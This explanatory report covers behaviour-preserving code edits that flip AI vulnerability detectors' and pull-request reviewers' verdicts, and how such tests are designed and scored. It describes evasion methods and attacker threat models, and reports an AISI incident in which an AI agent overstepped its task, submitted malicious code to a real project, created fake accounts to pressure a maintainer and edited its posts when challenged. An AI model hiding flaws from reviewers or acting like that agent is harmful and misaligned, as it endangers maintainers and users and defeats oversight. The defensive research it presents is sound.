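# Behaviour-Preserving Code Changes That Mislead AI Code Reviewers, and How Well Defences Hold Up

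## What behaviour-preserving code changes are and how AI reviewers read code

A semantics-preserving change is an edit to source code that leaves what the program does unchanged, such as consistently renaming a variable. Programmers often make such edits to keep code readable, and they used to have little bearing on security. They matter more now because AI models check code for weaknesses, and a model's verdict sometimes changes after such an edit. An author who wants a weakness to go undetected could then leave it in place and alter the text around it.

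### Pull requests and the tools that check them

Programmers usually change shared software by proposing edits. A programmer edits the files on a branch, which is a separate line of work, and then opens a pull request to ask for those edits to go into the main version. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a pull request on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, contains the author's description, a discussion, the results of automated tests and a line-by-line comparison of the old and new files. Reviewers comment, the author revises, and somebody merges or rejects the change. In open-source projects, the reviewers often don't know the author.

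Reviewers look for ordinary mistakes and for vulnerabilities. The *Software Vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers any flaw or weakness in code that an attacker could exploit. For example, a login page has a vulnerability if it skips the password check when the password field is empty. A backdoor is a weakness that someone deliberately put into the code to use later. (NIST's *backdoor* entry is broader and includes any undocumented way of getting into a computer system.) The login flaw could be a mistake or a backdoor, because the code would be the same in both cases.

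Two kinds of AI tool do this checking. The first, a vulnerability detector, takes a piece of code, usually one function (a named block that does one job), and labels it vulnerable or benign. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) describes such detectors as pass/fail gates that run before a merge without human review.

An AI reviewer reads a proposed change, comments on it and may approve or reject it. GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, analyses the whole repository (all the project's files) for context when it reviews a pull request. By default, it leaves comments, each with a severity label, and its review doesn't count towards the approvals a project requires. An organisation can switch on a preview feature that makes Copilot's approval count like a teammate's. According to GitHub, Copilot also takes a project's custom review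 instructions from the branch of the change's author, so the author controls those instructions as well as the code. GitHub advises adding a human review.

A detector given one isolated function and a reviewer given a whole project do fairly different tasks, so a result about one is only weak evidence about the other.

### One function in two versions

Here is a small function in the language C. It multiplies the price of an item by the number bought.

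```c
int total_price(int price, int quantity) {
    int total = price * quantity;
    return total;
}
```

And here it is again after two edits.

```c
int total_price(int price, int quantity) {
    /* Multiply the price of one item by the number bought. */
    int amount = price * quantity;
    return amount;
}
```

The word `int` marks a whole number. The variable `total` has become `amount` in both places. The line between `/*` and `*/` is a comment, which is a note for human readers. With a price of 3 and a quantity of 4, both versions return 12. They also agree for every other pair of numbers, including pairs so large that the multiplication goes wrong, which count because failures are part of a program's behaviour.

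Renaming preserves behaviour only if every use of the name changes with it. If the edit had changed `total` in one place and not the other, the program would no longer compile. If it had changed the function's own name, `total_price`, every other file that uses the function would need the same change. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, therefore rename only what the supplied snippet defines. They exclude cases where a program looks something up by name while it runs, and they check that renaming leaves the code's structure identical apart from the names.

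### What a compiler receives and what a language model receives

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. It first splits the text into tokens according to the programming language's fixed grammar. Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TokDrift*, give the example of `x+1`, which always yields three tokens (a name, an operator and a number), even with extra spaces between them.

In the price function, the compiler discards the comment early on. It uses the name `total` only to connect the line that stores a value to the line that returns it, so `amount` would work equally well. *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019) lists comments and variable names among the things lost at compile time, unless the programmer asks for debugging information. It also shows a `for` loop and a `while` loop that compile to the same machine instructions.

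Decompilers, which reconstruct readable code from machine instructions, typically have to print placeholders such as `VAR1` in place of the original names. Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*, reviewed 405 studies going back to 1973 and still describe names and comments as "often absent or only partially preserved" in compiled programs.

A language model also starts from tokens, but different ones. Its tokeniser, the component that cuts up the text, learned which runs of characters are common from a large body of writing. It keeps common runs as single tokens and splits rarer words into pieces, without regard for grammar. Li and colleagues give an example in which a model was translating a program into another language. The tokeniser had split `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`. Adding a single space after the full stop kept the word `factorial`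 whole, and the model's translation went from wrong to right.

Each token corresponds to its own list of numbers, and the model takes those numbers as input. The two price functions therefore differ for a language model from the first layer onwards. The comment, which the compiler discarded, adds about a dozen tokens to the same sequence as the code.

None of this means the verdict has to change. A model can learn that two token sequences represent the same program, and the models Li and colleagues tested seem mostly to have done so. They ran nine models on bug fixing, code summarising and code translation, changing only spacing or naming style. Average accuracy changed by −2.90 to +0.32 percentage points, depending on which spacing or naming rule they applied. These averages understate the effect because answers that became wrong cancel out answers that became right. The strongest model,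 Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, switched between right and wrong on about 6% of the inputs whose text had changed, and on as many as 60% under one rule.

Names also carry meaning, which probably matters more than tokens do. In ordinary code, a function called `sort` sorts, so a model trained on ordinary code will learn to rely on names. When Shen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo a function whose names suggested a different purpose, the model's summary followed the names. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), the task was to predict what a program does when it runs, which shouldn't depend on variable names. Removing the names still lowered performance, on one benchmark from 85.4% to 71.2% at the first attempt.

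Human readers also rely on names. Shen and colleagues cite research in which descriptive names helped programmers find defects faster and misleading cues gave them false first impressions. Relying on names is therefore sensible, but it leads to mistakes when the code contradicts the name and the reader still believes the name. Shen's and Li's groups tested models that are old by the standards of late 2026, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to newer ones. But a language model has only learned tendencies, whereas a compiler follows rules under which the two price functions are equivalent.

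### The families of edit

The literature on testing code models contains dozens of specific transformations, which fall into four broad families.

- Name edits replace the name of a variable or function everywhere it occurs.
- Comment edits add, remove or rearrange the notes that the compiler ignores.
- Inactive-code edits add material that never runs or whose result the program never uses.
- Restructuring edits write the same steps in another form, for instance a `while` loop in place of a `for` loop.

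*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) lists the first two as established groups. It reviews research that tests models by changing an input in a known way and checking whether the output changes as it should. Sun and colleagues use the first three, and divide inactive code into code behind a condition that is never true and code in a section that the compiler's preprocessor, which prepares the text for compiling, discards or leaves unused. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) includes a form of restructuring that swaps the two halves of an if/else block and reverses its condition, so that each half still runs in the same circumstances.

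Some families of changes need more care from a tester than others. Adding a comment almost never changes what the program does. Reordering two statements is safe only if neither depends on the other, which the tester has to check by analysing the program.

### How the research began

The idea came from image recognition, where researchers had found that tiny, deliberate changes to a picture's pixels, called adversarial examples, could make a model mislabel it. Code is harder to alter this way because a variable name can't be changed by a tiny amount, as a pixel can, and a careless edit can stop the program from running. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) worked around this by only renaming variables and adding unused ones, edits they could make safely without analysing the program.

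Their first target was code2vec, a model that predicts a suitable name for a piece of Java code from its contents. Given a routine that sorts a list, code2vec predicted "sort" with 98.54% confidence. The researchers then tested two separate changes that left the routine still sorting lists. Renaming one variable changed the prediction to "contains", with 99.97% confidence. Adding one unused variable instead changed it to "escape", with 100% confidence.

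The other targets were two graph networks, which process a program as a web of linked parts. Their task was to fill a blank in C# code with the right variable. In one case, a new name elsewhere in the file made the model choose a wrong variable of the right type, so the completed code would have compiled with a bug. Across the experiments, Yefet and colleagues made up to 94% of predictions wrong, and changed up to 89% to a specific wrong answer chosen in advance.

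Those numbers are high, but the method needed access to the inner workings of the model or a similar one, and neither task was code review. The authors did warn that a malicious developer might use the method to get code past a malware classifier or a bug finder.

Researchers next targeted pre-trained models such as CodeBERT, which learn from a large general collection of code and then get further training for one task. In 2022, a method called ALERT tested renaming on CodeBERT and its relative GraphCodeBERT. People sometimes date this step to 2023, but the studies from that year mostly broadened it.

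Tian, Chen and Jin (2023), in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, presented CODA, a method that combines renaming with restructuring statements. They applied it to CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on five classification tasks, including predicting vulnerabilities, deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and sorting programs by what they do. In their example, CodeBERT labelled a sorting function "sort" with 96.52% confidence. After the function's `for` loops were rewritten as `while` loops and two names were changed, CodeBERT labelled it "palindrome" with 90.88% confidence.

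In *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) introduced RNNS, an attack that uses only renaming and needs only the model's output. They tested it on 18 combinations of model and dataset in C, Java and Python. The models had to detect vulnerabilities, spot duplicated code, identify a program's author or say which exercise a program solves. Both 2023 teams also added altered examples to the training data as a possible defence.

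Most of these early experiments tested models on naming, matching and sorting code. Only the vulnerability task resembles what a security reviewer does, and in that task the models labelled code without seeing the surrounding project or being able to question the author. The experiments establish that the weakness exists in code models generally, but they weren't designed to measure how often it would let a bad pull request through.

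### Two ways to get a vulnerable program wrong

Zhang and colleagues report that, before any renaming, their three models all scored about 97% or better at detecting duplicated code, but between 63.65% and 67.02% at detecting vulnerabilities, a task with two possible answers. A model with that accuracy will miss many vulnerable functions that nobody has altered, so if it misses one with a renamed variable, the renaming may not be the cause.

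A model can miss a defect because the defect is hard to see, perhaps depending on code in another file or on a subtle rule about memory. It can also miss a defect because an irrelevant change altered its verdict, so that it flags the original code but clears an edited copy with the same defect. Telling these failures apart requires running the model on both versions.

Sun and colleagues use two measures to separate vulnerabilities that a detector misses because they are difficult from those it misses because the code was edited. Clean recall is the share of vulnerable samples flagged before any edit. Complete resistance is the share of those flagged samples that stay flagged under every edit tested. Suppose a detector flags 70 of 100 vulnerable functions. Testers then apply several behaviour-preserving edits to each of the 70, one at a time, and 50 stay flagged every time. Clean recall is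 70%, and complete resistance is 50 out of 70, or about 71%. Complete resistance leaves out the 30 original misses because an edit can't hide a function that the detector never flagged, and counting those misses as survivors would make the detector look more robust than it is.

These two numbers are not enough to judge a detector, even together. A detector that labelled every function vulnerable would score 100% on both, but it would be useless because it would also flag all the sound code. Consistent verdicts are useful only if the model can also tell sound code from vulnerable code.

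## Deciding which authors and which kinds of change to test against

Complete resistance covers only the edits a tester tried, so the result depends on which edits they chose. On the same samples, testing only renaming will give a figure at least as high as testing both renaming and added comments. To choose well, a tester needs what security researchers call a threat model, which here is a description of who the code's author is, what they can change, what they know about the reviewer and what they want.

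*SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 149 papers on AI tools for code, separates threats at training time from threats at inference time, when the model is in use. An attacker can add training examples that teach the model to miss certain vulnerabilities, or leave the model unchanged and alter the code it reads at inference time. Semantics-preserving edits to a submission are an inference-time threat, so even a model trained on clean data can be vulnerable to them.

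### Who the author is

An outside contributor has an account on the hosting site but no standing in the project. An insider, such as an employee, has colleagues' trust, can see the AI reviewer's comments on earlier changes, and may be able to change its settings.

Someone who steals an employee's account gets the employee's permissions and reputation, but not necessarily their knowledge of the code. Two companies reported such intrusions in November 2026. The password manager company 1Password (2026) began investigating on 19 November after seeing signs that an attacker had got into an employee's GitHub account. The attacker used the account to read source code and push malicious code to internal services, which then downloaded customers' account details, but didn't reach the stored passwords. The other company was Todoist, whose case also involved an AI reviewer.

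A familiar name on a pull request is weak evidence that the code is safe. If an AI reviewer can see who submitted a change, a tester can give it the same change twice, once under a trusted account and once under an unknown one.

An AI agent always acts through some account, so it has the permissions of an outside contributor, an employee or an intruder. Unlike a human with the same permissions, it can keep trying for a long time at little cost, and it may submit a malicious change that its operator never asked for.

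### What the author can edit

In a test of a vulnerability detector, the author usually controls only the text of one function. A pull request's author controls the title, the description and any file in the branch, which can include build and test scripts. If the reviewer is a tool like Copilot, which reads its custom instructions from the author's branch, the author controls those too. Authors don't control spacing in a project that automatically reformats all its code, so testing spacing changes there is of little use.

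The text around the code can matter as much as the code. Software engineering researcher Spinellis (2026) describes a paper in which attackers bias an AI reviewer through a pull request's metadata, the information attached to the code. This attack differs from renaming a variable, but one author could do both.

If a tester changes the variable names and the description together and the verdict flips, either change could be responsible. To measure the effect of semantics-preserving edits alone, the tester has to keep the description, the account and the rest of the project the same. To find out how a reviewer would do in practice, the tester should let the author change everything a real author could. The two tests will probably give different figures for the same reviewer, and a project deciding whether to rely on that reviewer needs the second figure more.

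### What the author knows about the reviewer

Studies commonly assume one of three levels of access to the model.

- With access to the model weights, which are the numbers a model learned in training, an author can calculate how a change to the text would affect the verdict.
- With transfer, the author prepares an alteration against one model and uses it on a different model. This works only as far as the two models make the same mistakes.
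- With answers only, the author submits code, sees what the model returns and revises the code in response.

Papers often call access to the weights "white-box" and the other two "black-box". An early attack by Yefet and colleagues relied on the weights, while another by Zhang and colleagues used only the model's answers.

For a commercial reviewer built on a private model, transfer and answers only are the realistic levels, because the vendor doesn't release the weights. But some companies build reviewers on open-weight models. Prasad (2026), in *State-of-the-art code reviews for less than $2*, describes how Todoist began using open models in its in-house reviewer, Doistbot, and routing work between models to keep costs down. An author who knew which open model was in use could download its weights. They still wouldn't have a full copy of the reviewer, since its verdict also depends on its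 instructions and on which project files it reads.

"Answers only" covers a wide range of access. In an experiment, the author may get thousands of answers, each with a confidence score. In a pull request, the author usually gets a few written comments and perhaps an approval, and each attempt leaves a record that a maintainer might notice. That record offers less protection if anyone can buy the reviewer, because the author can then get answers outside the target project. Studies at this level are hard to compare unless they state how many answers the author received and what the answers contained.

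An author may also know a good deal about a reviewer without having any access to it. In an article published on 3 November 2026, Prasad wrote that the first version of Doistbot received the changed lines along with instructions on the company's conventions, architecture and best practices, and that a later version temporarily lost access to the rest of the repository and so reasoned from incomplete context. Engineers often publish such accounts, so a tester should assume that a determined author has read them.

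If in doubt, it's safer to give the test author too much access than too little. A reviewer that withstands an author who has its weights will probably withstand one who sees only its answers, although an author using a clumsy method can fail even with the weights. Withstanding an author who sees only answers is much weaker evidence that the reviewer would withstand one who has the weights.

### What the author wants

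Discussions of deceptive code often mix up three goals that need different tests. The login page from the previous section, which skips the password check when the password field is empty, can illustrate all three.

An author may want to hide an existing defect. The login page already has the flaw, and the author changes the text around it without changing what the page does. Wu and colleagues describe this type of attack on vulnerability detectors. Complete resistance is the right measure for these attacks.

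An author can also reintroduce a fixed vulnerability, for example by submitting a change that undoes the project's earlier correction to the login page. This is the goal in the paper that Spinellis describes. The pull request changes what the program does, so it isn't a semantics-preserving change. It is a convenient test because the project's history contains both the flaw and the fix, and the tester knows for certain what the reviewer should find. However, a well-known fix may have been in a model's training data, in which case the model may do better on the test than it would on an unfamiliar flaw.

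An author who plants a new backdoor adds a weakness the program never had, such as a hidden second password for the login page. There is no earlier fix to compare with, so the tester has to write the backdoor and show that it works.

Semantics-preserving edits can still be useful for the last two goals. The tester writes the harmful change in a plain form and in a reworded form that behaves identically, then shows the reviewer each version separately. Both pull requests change what the program does, and only the rewording preserves behaviour. If the reviewer objects to the plain form but accepts the reworded one, the rewording changed its verdict. If it accepts both, it missed the harmful change even in plain form, so the rewording doesn't explain the miss.

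Wu and colleagues also describe attacks that make a detector raise enough false alarms to overwhelm the people who check its reports. A test that counts only missed vulnerabilities wouldn't detect these attacks.

### The AI Security Institute's test in July 2026

An AI agent submitted malicious code to a real project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that the agent, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, also created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code. It also reports that a human maintainer refused the code and that the investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

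In 122 runs, AISI asked seven models to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network, a task unrelated to code review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope, in ways that affected real people and organisations, in nine of its 43 runs. AISI counted 17 separate actions in those nine runs, plus two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of Mythos 5 runs with a malicious pull request would be smaller than nine in 43, which covers runs with any such action, since most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent.

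AISI also ran the tests under unusual conditions. It deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, a combination the public doesn't get. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But in other runs the agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

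The case shows that an agent can become a hostile outside contributor without anyone telling it to deceive people. The agent also changed what it had already posted when someone publicly challenged the pull request. The case provides no evidence about how well AI reviewers detect such code, because AISI credits a person with stopping it.

### The Todoist breach in November 2026

Todoist, a task-management app, had an AI reviewer when an intruder submitted harmful changes. Faisal (2026), in *Todoist Confirms Data Breach*, summarises the company's incident report. On 22 November, the intruder used a stolen login for the system that holds Todoist's code. They altered automated workflows (scripts that run when the code changes) in three repositories and used them to collect more logins. The next day they took over an employee's work account and downloaded email addresses and old password hashes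 (scrambled versions of passwords) for about 6% of users.

In *Todoist confirms data breach*, Fadilpašić (2026) gives the same percentage and traces the break-in to an employee's lost credentials. Todoist detected the intruder almost 27 hours after the break-in began, when its monitoring flagged an unexpected administrator account.

The reviewer's role became public a few days later, when Todoist's chief executive, Amir Salihefendić, wrote about it on X. Faisal (2026), in *Todoist's AI Code Reviewer Waved Through the Hacker's Data-Theft Code, CEO Admits*, quotes him saying that the reviewer handled the intruder's pull requests "like completely normal PRs". Salihefendić thought a junior developer would have raised the alarm. He said the reviewer missed the problem because his team hadn't told it to look for data exfiltration (copying data out of a system) and because the pull requests came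 from a trusted developer's account.

This is the company's own explanation after the event, and the articles report no experiment that separates the two causes. Todoist added a check for exfiltration on 24 November. Salihefendić says the reviewer now detects such attempts, but gives no figures for how many it catches or how often it objects to harmless changes. Faisal also does not say whether a person looked at the pull requests before they were merged. Prasad had described Doistbot as a complement to human review. A project's merge rules determine how far a merge may depend on an AI approval.

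The mix of models would complicate any attempt to repeat the failure. Salihefendić, the chief executive, said that the reviewer "runs on some of the best models right now" and believed that OpenAI's Astra 6.2 was one of them. If he isn't sure which models are in use, an intruder may not know either, so it is less realistic to assume that the intruder has access to the weights. Testers should also record which model handled each pull request, since a result for one model may not hold for the others.

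Neither case shows that anyone used semantics-preserving edits. At Todoist, the intruder's changes made the workflows do something new, and the published accounts don't mention any rewording to disguise them. If Salihefendić's explanation is right, the intruder didn't need to disguise them. In the AISI case, the reports describe malicious code and pressure on a maintainer, but don't suggest that the agent reworded the code to change a model's verdict. Both cases are evidence about hostile authors. Todoist's is also a warning about clean recall, because a reviewer that misses plainly written theft code has already failed, before any test on reworded versions.

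### Agents as authors

One incident under unusual conditions can't establish how often agents would behave like this, so AISI's researchers ran simulated versions of the original test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its human targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Both problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies, which makes it hard to dismiss the July incident as a quirk of one model.

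Evidence from more ordinary coding work is more reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four advanced models as coding assistants inside an AI company and confirmed no instances of sabotage of safety research. In later AISI tests, neither Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, nor Claude Opus 4.7 attempted such sabotage spontaneously, but Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of the older Opus 4.6.

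These tests are closer to the daily work of an agent that writes pull requests than a hacking challenge is. However, a model may behave well in them because it suspects a test, and AISI says it can't rule this out. In the July incident, the same suspicion may have led to worse behaviour, since a model that believes its targets are imaginary has less reason to hold back. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right for code review too, because a maintainer who receives a malicious pull request is no better off if the agent thought the project was fictional.

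Models also sometimes refuse to take part in tests. Souly and colleagues observed frequent refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, and AISI later found that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 refused substantially less often. But these refusals concerned safety research, and neither study measured how often a model declines to plant a defect or reword vulnerable code. The rate could be quite different when a request is openly about deceiving a reviewer.

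Refusals can distort a test in which an agent plays the author. Suppose a tester asks an agent for 100 altered submissions, the agent refuses 40 times, and 15 of the 60 submissions it writes get past the reviewer. The attack success rate is 15% of requests or 25% of submissions. The 25% describes the reviewer's performance. The 15% also depends on how often the agent refuses, so it could rise with the next version of the agent even if the reviewer stayed the same. Testers can avoid this problem by making the edits with a fixed-rule program, which can't refuse.

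Refusals give a project little protection. If one model refuses a request, the person can try another or write the code by hand, and the reviewer then has to judge the code without knowing about the refusal.

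## Checking that a test is valid and measuring the result

When a detector clears an edited function, it is wrong only if the original function was vulnerable and the edited one still is. If the edit accidentally removed the flaw, or the dataset mislabelled a harmless function as vulnerable, the verdict is correct, and counting it as an evasion makes the detector look weaker than it is. Researchers have documented both errors in widely used material, so it makes sense to check the programs before counting verdicts.

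### What each check on an edited program establishes

This C function counts the items in an order that cost something. The word `continue` makes it skip the free ones.

```c
int count_paid(const int prices[], int n) {
    int paid = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (prices[i] == 0) continue;
        paid++;
    }
    return paid;
}
```

A program that restructures code might turn the `for` loop into a `while` loop like this.

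```c
int count_paid(const int prices[], int n) {
    int paid = 0;
    int i = 0;
    while (i < n) {
        if (prices[i] == 0) continue;
        paid++;
        i++;
    }
    return paid;
}
```

The two versions behave differently, although they look equivalent. In the `for` version, `i++` still runs after `continue`, but in the `while` version `continue` skips it, so the function examines the same free item forever.

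A parser accepts both versions, but it checks only that the text follows the language's grammar. It would also accept a function that uses an undeclared variable.

A compiler catches the undeclared variable because it checks that names exist and types match. But it doesn't compare one program with another, and it accepts the endless loop.

Running the project's tests compares behaviour only on the inputs those tests include. Both versions pass any test in which every item costs money. Tests also tend to check that features work, so they may pass whether or not the code has a vulnerability.

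A proof-of-concept exploit is an executable test that triggers the vulnerability. If it works on the edited program, the vulnerability has survived, which is the most important thing to check in a study of evasion. However, a working exploit is only weak evidence that the edit didn't break the rest of the program. A failed exploit is harder to interpret, because the edit may have removed the vulnerability or only blocked the route that this exploit uses.

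### Checks on isolated functions

Most datasets of vulnerable code contain single functions without the projects around them, so testers usually can't run the code. Sun and colleagues, who had this problem with their 5,000 C and C++ functions, first applied rules specific to each type of edit, such as that a new variable name must be legal and not already in use. Then they ran Tree-sitter, a parser that keeps going after an error, on all 5,000. Isolated functions often contain errors before any edit because they refer to types defined elsewhere, so an edit passed if it added no new errors, and about 99.5% of edits passed.

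A stricter check used 2,000 functions that compile on their own with a few standard headers added. CodeAstra, one of the detectors in the study, had flagged 1,434 of these as vulnerable. All 1,434 still compiled after each of the four edits that insert a comment or inactive code. After renaming, 131 (9.1%) failed to compile because of clashes with names that the headers define, such as `printf`. Renaming had passed the parser about 98% of the time on CodeAstra's functions, so the compiler caught many failures that the parser missed.

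Sun and colleagues counted the 131 as failed attacks, but the compile check covered only CodeAstra's functions, so the renaming results for other detectors may include some broken programs. The compiler also only checked the code and didn't produce a program, and the researchers don't claim that the edited functions behave identically when run. The evidence that the edits preserve behaviour is therefore strongest for comments and inactive code, which can't affect the result if the code compiles, and weaker for renaming, which leaves more room for error.

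Other published transformations have proved much less reliable. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 28 publications with 94 transformations that supposedly preserve behaviour. They applied 39 of these, using code shared by four of the publications, read up to 20 results from each transformation, and found that 23 changed what the code does. One moved the declaration of a loop variable inside the first loop, so a later loop referred to a variable that no longer existed. A renaming tool hadn't allowed for assembly code inside C functions.

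One bad result was enough to exclude a transformation, so excluding 23 of the 39 doesn't mean that the same share of edited functions were wrong. Some errors probably came from running the tools on kinds of code that their authors had never tried. The 16 transformations that passed could still be unsafe, since one that breaks a tenth of all functions has about a 12% chance of producing 20 good results in a row. Readers should treat a study's success rates with some suspicion if it calls its edits semantics-preserving but reports no check.

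### Checks that run an exploit

In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test an attacker that rewrites working code in response to the reviewer's objections. Its edits deliberately change the code's behaviour, so they needed stronger evidence than a successful compile, which does not show whether the vulnerability is still there. They built AFCRA-Bench, a set of test cases with 159 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from 132 projects in eight programming languages.

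They started from a dataset that links 11,873 disclosed vulnerabilities to the changes that fixed them. They kept the vulnerabilities with a known weakness type and accessible code from before and after the fix. Then they built both versions and ran the projects' tests, which left 324 candidates. To stop a few common weaknesses from dominating, they took at most three vulnerabilities of each type, and at most one per project within a type. That gave 158, and they added one from another benchmark.

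The researchers found or wrote an exploit for every case and accepted it only if it worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the developers' fixed version. An exploit that also worked on the fixed version would be triggering something other than the intended vulnerability.

During an experiment, a separate AI agent runs the exploit on the exact code the attacker submitted. If the attacker's changes have blocked the original route, the agent may adapt the exploit to use another route, but the adapted exploit must still fail on the developers' fix. Exploiting a different weakness doesn't count. If the reviewer approves the code and the agent can't confirm that it is exploitable, the attack counts as a failure.

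To check these outcomes, a researcher rated 66 pieces of code without being told which were which. Half were revisions that a reviewer had approved and the exploit had shown to be vulnerable, and half were the developers' fixes for the same vulnerabilities. The researcher was unsure about two, and 61 of the other 64 ratings (95.3%) matched the exploit results. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.91. Counting the two unsure ratings as disagreements lowers agreement to 61 of 66, or 92.4%.

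That is good evidence that the successes in the study are real, though it depends on one person's judgement. It can't show how many successes the agent missed, because the sample included no attacks that the agent had recorded as failures.

Running exploits limits the sample to fewer, less typical cases. Nearly half of AFCRA-Bench is Node.js code, and only nine cases are in C. Sun and colleagues tested 5,000 C and C++ functions but couldn't execute them. I'd trust an individual success in AFCRA-Bench more, but the larger set allows much finer comparisons between edits.

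### Whether the original code was vulnerable

Large datasets usually get their labels from security fixes. The collectors find a change that fixed a vulnerability and label the earlier version of every function it touched as vulnerable. But programmers often tidy nearby code in the same change, or adjust other functions to fit the fix.

In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) measured how often such labels are right, mostly by having three people examine 50 functions labelled vulnerable. In the popular CodeXGLUE dataset, 24% of the labels were correct. For two others, BigVul and DiverseVul, they cite an earlier check that found 25% and 60%. In their own dataset, PrimeVul, 86% or 92% were correct, depending on which of two labelling methods they used.

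Other researchers have found the same problem. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) checked whether the labelled code was relevant to the reported vulnerability, but did not test whether anyone could exploit it. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) gives the share of inaccurate labels in that study as 20% to 71%. *R+R* (2025) describes data for automatic program repair in which correct code is labelled as faulty and vulnerabilities are filed under the wrong type.

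Sun and colleagues took 3,000 functions from PrimeVul and 1,000 each from BigVul and DiverseVul. If the published label-accuracy figures hold for those functions, between about 3,430 and 3,610 of the 5,000 are actually vulnerable, and roughly 1,400 to 1,570 are not. This estimate is crude because the accuracy figures come from small samples, but it suggests that in a fair number of the study's "evasions", the detector changed from a wrong verdict to a right one. This could make the detectors look more or less robust than they are, depending on whether verdicts on mislabelled functions flip more easily than verdicts on the others, which nobody has measured.

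Even a correct label may be impossible to work out from the function alone. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, give the example of a function that divides by a number it receives from elsewhere. The program crashes if that number is zero, and whether it can be zero depends on the code that calls the function. They concluded that more than 90% of functions in the most popular datasets can't be judged without such context. Yet a simple model given only word counts scored about as well as leading detectors.

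When a detector flags an isolated function, it may be reacting to the words in the code. If rewording the function changes the verdict, the rewording may have removed a verbal cue, and the detector may never have found the flaw. The changed verdict is still a failure if the detector decides what gets merged.

One remedy is to test each vulnerable function together with its fixed version. Cichoń and Dmitruk give a detector credit only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one. A detector that ignores the code and flags any function with probability p will get p(1 − p) of the pairs right, and it will get the same share backwards, clearing the vulnerable version and flagging the fixed one. Subtracting the backwards share from the correct share therefore gives zero for guessing, whatever the value of p. This difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero for 37 of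 the 68 models they tested. GPT-5.2 flagged about 93% of the vulnerable functions but got only 11.1% of pairs right, because it usually flagged the fixed version too.

### The measures and their denominators

Suppose a test includes N functions labelled vulnerable, and the detector flags F of them before any edit. An edit "flips" a function if the detector flags the original but not the edited copy. Let B be the number of functions that one particular edit flips, and U the number that at least one edit flips.

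- Clean recall = F ÷ N
- Conditional attack success rate = B ÷ F for one edit, or U ÷ F for the whole set of edits
- Complete resistance = (F − U) ÷ F
- Recall drop = U ÷ N, in percentage points

The attack success rate is "conditional" because it leaves out functions the detector had already missed. For the whole set of edits, this rate and complete resistance always add up to 100%. Recall drop is a share of all N functions and measures how much the edits reduce detection overall. It can make a poor detector look better than it is, because one that flags only 20% of vulnerable functions can't lose more than 20 points, even if the edits make it miss all of them.

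Studies also need a rule for answers that aren't a clear verdict. Sun and colleagues counted a flip only when the model returned a valid answer of "benign", and treated refusals and garbled answers as resistance. Over 99.9% of answers were valid, so the rule had little effect on their results, but it could have a large effect with a model that often refuses.

### GPT-5-mini as a worked example

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini flagged 3,681 of the 5,000 functions, a recall of 73.62% before any edits. Sun and colleagues then applied each of five edits separately to every flagged function. The individual edits flipped the model's verdict on 10.62%, 17.58%, 18.34%, 21.57% and 28.14% of these functions. The verdict flipped under at least one edit for 1,621 of them (44.04%).

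That leaves 2,060 functions that stayed flagged every time. Complete resistance is 2,060 out of 3,681, or 55.96%. Those 2,060 functions are 41.2% of all 5,000, so under these five edits the detector's recall falls from 73.62% to 41.2%, a drop of 32.42 points. The success rate of the best single edit, 28.14%, badly understates how often an author who can try all five will succeed.

Combining the single rates as if they were independent would instead overestimate how many functions flip. The chance that none of the five edits flips a function would be 0.8938 × 0.8242 × 0.8166 × 0.7843 × 0.7186, or about 34%, so about 66% of functions would flip under at least one edit. The real figure is 22 points lower because the edits tended to flip the same functions. There were roughly 3,540 flips across 1,621 functions, so each of these functions flipped under an average of 2.2 of the five edits.

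GPT-5-mini's verdict seems to have been easier to change on some functions than on others. So if one edit fails on a function, the others are less likely to work on it than their average rates suggest. The overlap may also come partly from the researchers preparing all five edits against the same model, which wasn't GPT-5-mini. An edit made in a different way might change the verdict on functions where these five didn't.

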